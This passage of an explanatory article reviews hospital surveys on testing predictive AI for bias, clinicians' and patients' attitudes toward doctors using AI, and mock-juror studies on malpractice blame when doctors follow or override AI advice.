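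On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence offered all US hospitals free integration with their electronic health record systems, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). Like Practice Fusion's software, the service is free to doctors and earns money from drug advertising. That similarity is a good reason for hospitals to track what their doctors prescribe after adopting the tool, though it is not evidence that anyone has paid to influence its answers.

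Tracking prescriptions alone won't show why they changed. If prescriptions for one blood thinner rise after a hospital switches the tool on, the reason could be the tool, a new guideline, a lower price or a different mix of patients. Comparing doctors who use the tool with those who don't can also mislead, because the users are younger on average and may prescribe differently anyway. A hospital can largely avoid both problems by switching the tool on at randomly chosen clinics this month and at the others in six months, and comparing their prescribing in the meantime. The Bronx trial did this for an opioid default, and only had to change the settings at half of its sites.

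## Surveys of hospitals and clinicians, and studies of legal blame

A hospital can detect a bias that no single doctor could see, but only if someone there tests for it. The best figures on how many hospitals do this come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. The survey covers predictive models, such as sepsis scores, that run inside the electronic record or open from it. It does not cover a service like OpenEvidence when a doctor uses it separately from the record.

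### How many hospitals test their tools

Of the 2,425 hospitals that answered survey questions about predictive models in 2023, about 65% used them, according to the University of Minnesota. Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs that 61% of the hospitals using models had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system were more likely to test. Yet hospitals that buy ready-made models arguably have more need to test them, because the developer may have trained them on data from other hospitals' patients. Of the hospitals that used models, 79% had some from the company that supplied their record system.

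*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 and that 74% of those tested for bias. By the same count, which includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, 73% were already testing for bias in 2023. Most of the difference from the earlier figure of 44% comes from this looser count.

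| Hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that test their models has barely changed, but more hospitals now test most of the models they use. In 2024, 79% also said they evaluated or monitored models after installing them.

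A further 21% answered "don't know" on bias, which leaves only about 5% who said they tested nothing. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model for bias, a doctor on the ward is unlikely to know either.

Smaller and poorer hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI and less likely to test it. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among the hospitals that used it, independent, rural and small ones were also less likely to report testing it locally.

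The hospitals reported their own practices, and only 51% of those approached in 2024 responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for hospital size, ownership and region, but this doesn't correct the results if hospitals with good testing programmes were more willing to respond. "Tested for bias" could mean a single comparison before installation or a yearly audit. The model tested could also be one that predicts missed appointments, since the survey covers scheduling and billing as well as care. A hospital could answer yes to every question without having measured whether its clinicians catch a model's errors.

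### What clinicians say about trusting AI

Doctors often say that they trust AI and also that someone must supervise it. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 doctors in Saudi Arabia, 82% trusted AI recommendations at least partly and 64% believed AI would always need human oversight, so at least 92 doctors gave both answers. The two views are compatible, but a hospital can't learn from either one what these doctors do when they see a recommendation. In the experiment with the invented drug, doctors' ratings of the AI's reliability didn't predict how closely they followed it.

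A randomised experiment can measure the effect of trust more directly by varying whom doctors think the advice comes from. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports such a study, in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human.

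This is relevant to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection to the trial of AI-trained doctors, that wrong information misleads people wherever it comes from. If doctors defer to plausible advice in general, labelling a recommendation "AI-generated" probably won't make them check it more carefully. Deferring to a specialist is usually reasonable, because the specialist can ask questions and examine the patient, but deferring to a tool that has processed only part of the notes is riskier. Equal rates of adoption don't show how well the internists separated good advice from bad, because they could have checked both sources carefully or neither.

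The share of doctors who worry about blame varies widely between surveys. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys and estimated that 38% of respondents were concerned about accountability when AI misdiagnoses. The individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 9% to 73%, so the pooled estimate is of little use. Familiarity with AI may explain some of the spread. In one survey, 77% of respondents were familiar with AI and 19% were concerned about accountability, while in another, 28% were familiar and 85% were concerned. Respondents in the two surveys were similar in country and seniority, which makes this explanation more plausible, but two surveys are too few to prove it.

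Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Reputation with colleagues and patients

Doctors may lose standing with their peers if they are seen to use AI at all. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians each read about a doctor who used no generative AI, used it as the main basis for a decision, or used it to verify one. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the clinicians rated the doctor who relied on AI lower for clinical skill and competence than the doctor who used none. The doctor who used it only to verify a decision was also rated lower, but by a smaller margin.

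The public reacts similarly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults read a brief description of a doctor and rated the doctor's competence at 3.85 when it did not mention AI and 3.58 when it mentioned AI for treatment. Their willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15. These differences are small, and patients who already know their doctor may not react this way to more than a brief description. But if doctors expect such reactions, some will use AI without telling anyone, and a colleague reviewing the case won't know there was an AI output to check.

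Disagreeing openly with an AI may reduce patients' trust in a clinician. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who then consulted an AI system for a second opinion. Participants found Dr. Alex's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, but saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed. Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot and the sessions were about everyday stress, so the result is only weak evidence of what happens when a doctor overrides a tool in front of a patient.

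### Blame for following and for rejecting advice

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes its position that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify their decisions.

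This means a doctor can be blamed for either accepting or rejecting a tool's advice. If Ruth Hale's doctor accepts the tool's diagnosis of pneumonia and Hale dies of the clot, the doctor is responsible for the wrong diagnosis. If the doctor rejects the tool's correct advice to lower the dose of blood thinner and Hale bleeds, the doctor is also responsible, and the record may show that the software had advised otherwise. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* adds that once an accurate tool becomes part of standard care, doctors could also face liability for ignoring it.

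*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes the liability rules at a branch of Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital. Clinicians are liable for the resulting harm if they skip the mandatory verification or override a correct AI recommendation, even though they have to decide before anyone knows whether the recommendation is correct. The developer is liable for proven design flaws, inadequate training data and known errors it failed to fix.

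### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

In a study published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors assign this blame. More than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, one involving bleeding in the brain and the other lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The table shows how many sided with the plaintiff, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

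| Role of the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with no AI, an AI that had also missed the abnormality did not significantly reduce the share who sided against the radiologist, but one that had flagged it raised that share by about 15 to 17 percentage points. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images, so a plaintiff's lawyer might easily prove that the software disagreed.

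Participants were less likely to side with the plaintiff against the radiologist when they learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. With this information, 34.0% sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 56.4% in the lung cancer case, both lower than any figure in the table for the same case.

These percentages reflect the views of individuals who read a short description, not the chance of losing a lawsuit. Real jurors hear much more detail and discuss the case with each other. The experiment also covers only rejections that turned out to be mistakes. It leaves out cases in which a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, which spares the patient a needless scan and doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

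Doctors will still remember the cases that go to court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that radiologists will order extra scans to protect themselves, which raises costs and worries patients. Fear of a lawsuit makes doctors more likely to accept an AI tool's flags but no better at telling which are correct, so a tool that often raises false alarms will lead to more unnecessary tests.

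A later study by Bernstein's team in *Nature Health* tested whether a different workflow would protect the radiologist from blame. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who found no brain bleed on a scan the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

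A second reading takes time, and it may not catch many more errors. In the heart-sound trial, judging before seeing the tool's answer did not improve overall accuracy. Jurors could therefore be rewarding a procedure because it looks careful. Their approval would still help a radiologist who is sued, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as evidence that the procedure makes patients safer.

### The same dose, judged differently

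Blame for treatment decisions follows a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

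The researchers had collected those answers in March 2020, before most people had used a language model. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and doctors. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions count for more there than in a US jury trial.

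| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, accepted | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, rejected | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

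Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose. That result is weak evidence about AI, because this doctor also departed from normal practice. The first two rows are a better comparison because in both, the patient got the standard dose and was harmed. US and German adults rated the doctor as less reasonable when the AI had recommended a different dose. German doctors' ratings differed in the same direction, but the difference could be due to chance.

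Following wrong advice seems to attract less blame than rejecting right advice. Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctors who accepted the AI's recommendation had followed advice that was wrong for the patient, yet US adults rated them higher than those who rejected it. The later results are weaker. Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, and all three newer groups judged accepting and rejecting the high dose about equally. Each newer group's average rating was also above the neutral 4 in every version, so respondents generally judged the doctors favorably.

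Tacconelli and colleagues caution that they tested one invented oncology case and that the patient always came to harm. A doctor's risk of being found liable also depends on how likely harm is in the first place:

*risk of liability* = *P*(harm) × *P*(found liable if harm occurs)

In an invented example, a court would find a doctor liable for harm in 50% of cases if she had followed the AI's advice and 75% if she had overridden it. If she estimates a 30% risk of harm from following the advice and 10% from overriding it, overriding is legally safer, with a 7.5% risk of liability compared with 15%. If she estimates the risk of harm from following the advice at only 12%, her risk of liability from following it falls to 6%. Overriding is then still slightly safer for the patient, but it is legally riskier for her. With these numbers, she has a legal incentive to act against the patient's interest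 whenever following the advice is more dangerous than overriding it, but less than one and a half times as dangerous. This incentive therefore matters most in close decisions, where a doctor's doubts are also hardest to defend, and least when the AI makes a gross error.

### From mock cases to real disputes

Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist, so researchers have largely had to use invented cases. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examined 17 real disputes over AI systems for diagnosing children. It attributed seven to defects in the algorithm, seven to improper use by hospitals or doctors, two to biased training data and one to several causes. It judged that liability had fallen on the wrong party in 11 of the 17, for example on a hospital for a flaw in the algorithm. These numbers may be unreliable, because the paper sorts all 17 disputes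 by the cause of misdiagnosis but also says that only 12 concerned misdiagnosis.

Public opinion would probably not correct such mistakes. Bettelheim cites work by Johns Hopkins researchers in JAMA Health Forum, which found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers explain this by saying that people think the human operator controls the technology. Hale's doctor decides whether to prescribe the antibiotics, but doesn't control whether the software reads the note about her knee operation.

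In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. A liability shield would reduce the pressure to defer to the tool, but it could also weaken a doctor's incentive to check its output. Disclosure would help doctors more directly in court, because the mock jurors were more lenient once they knew how often the AI was wrong. A doctor needs the tool's error rate to use that defence, but after 28 December the US certification rules will no longer require health record software companies to disclose how their predictive tools perform.
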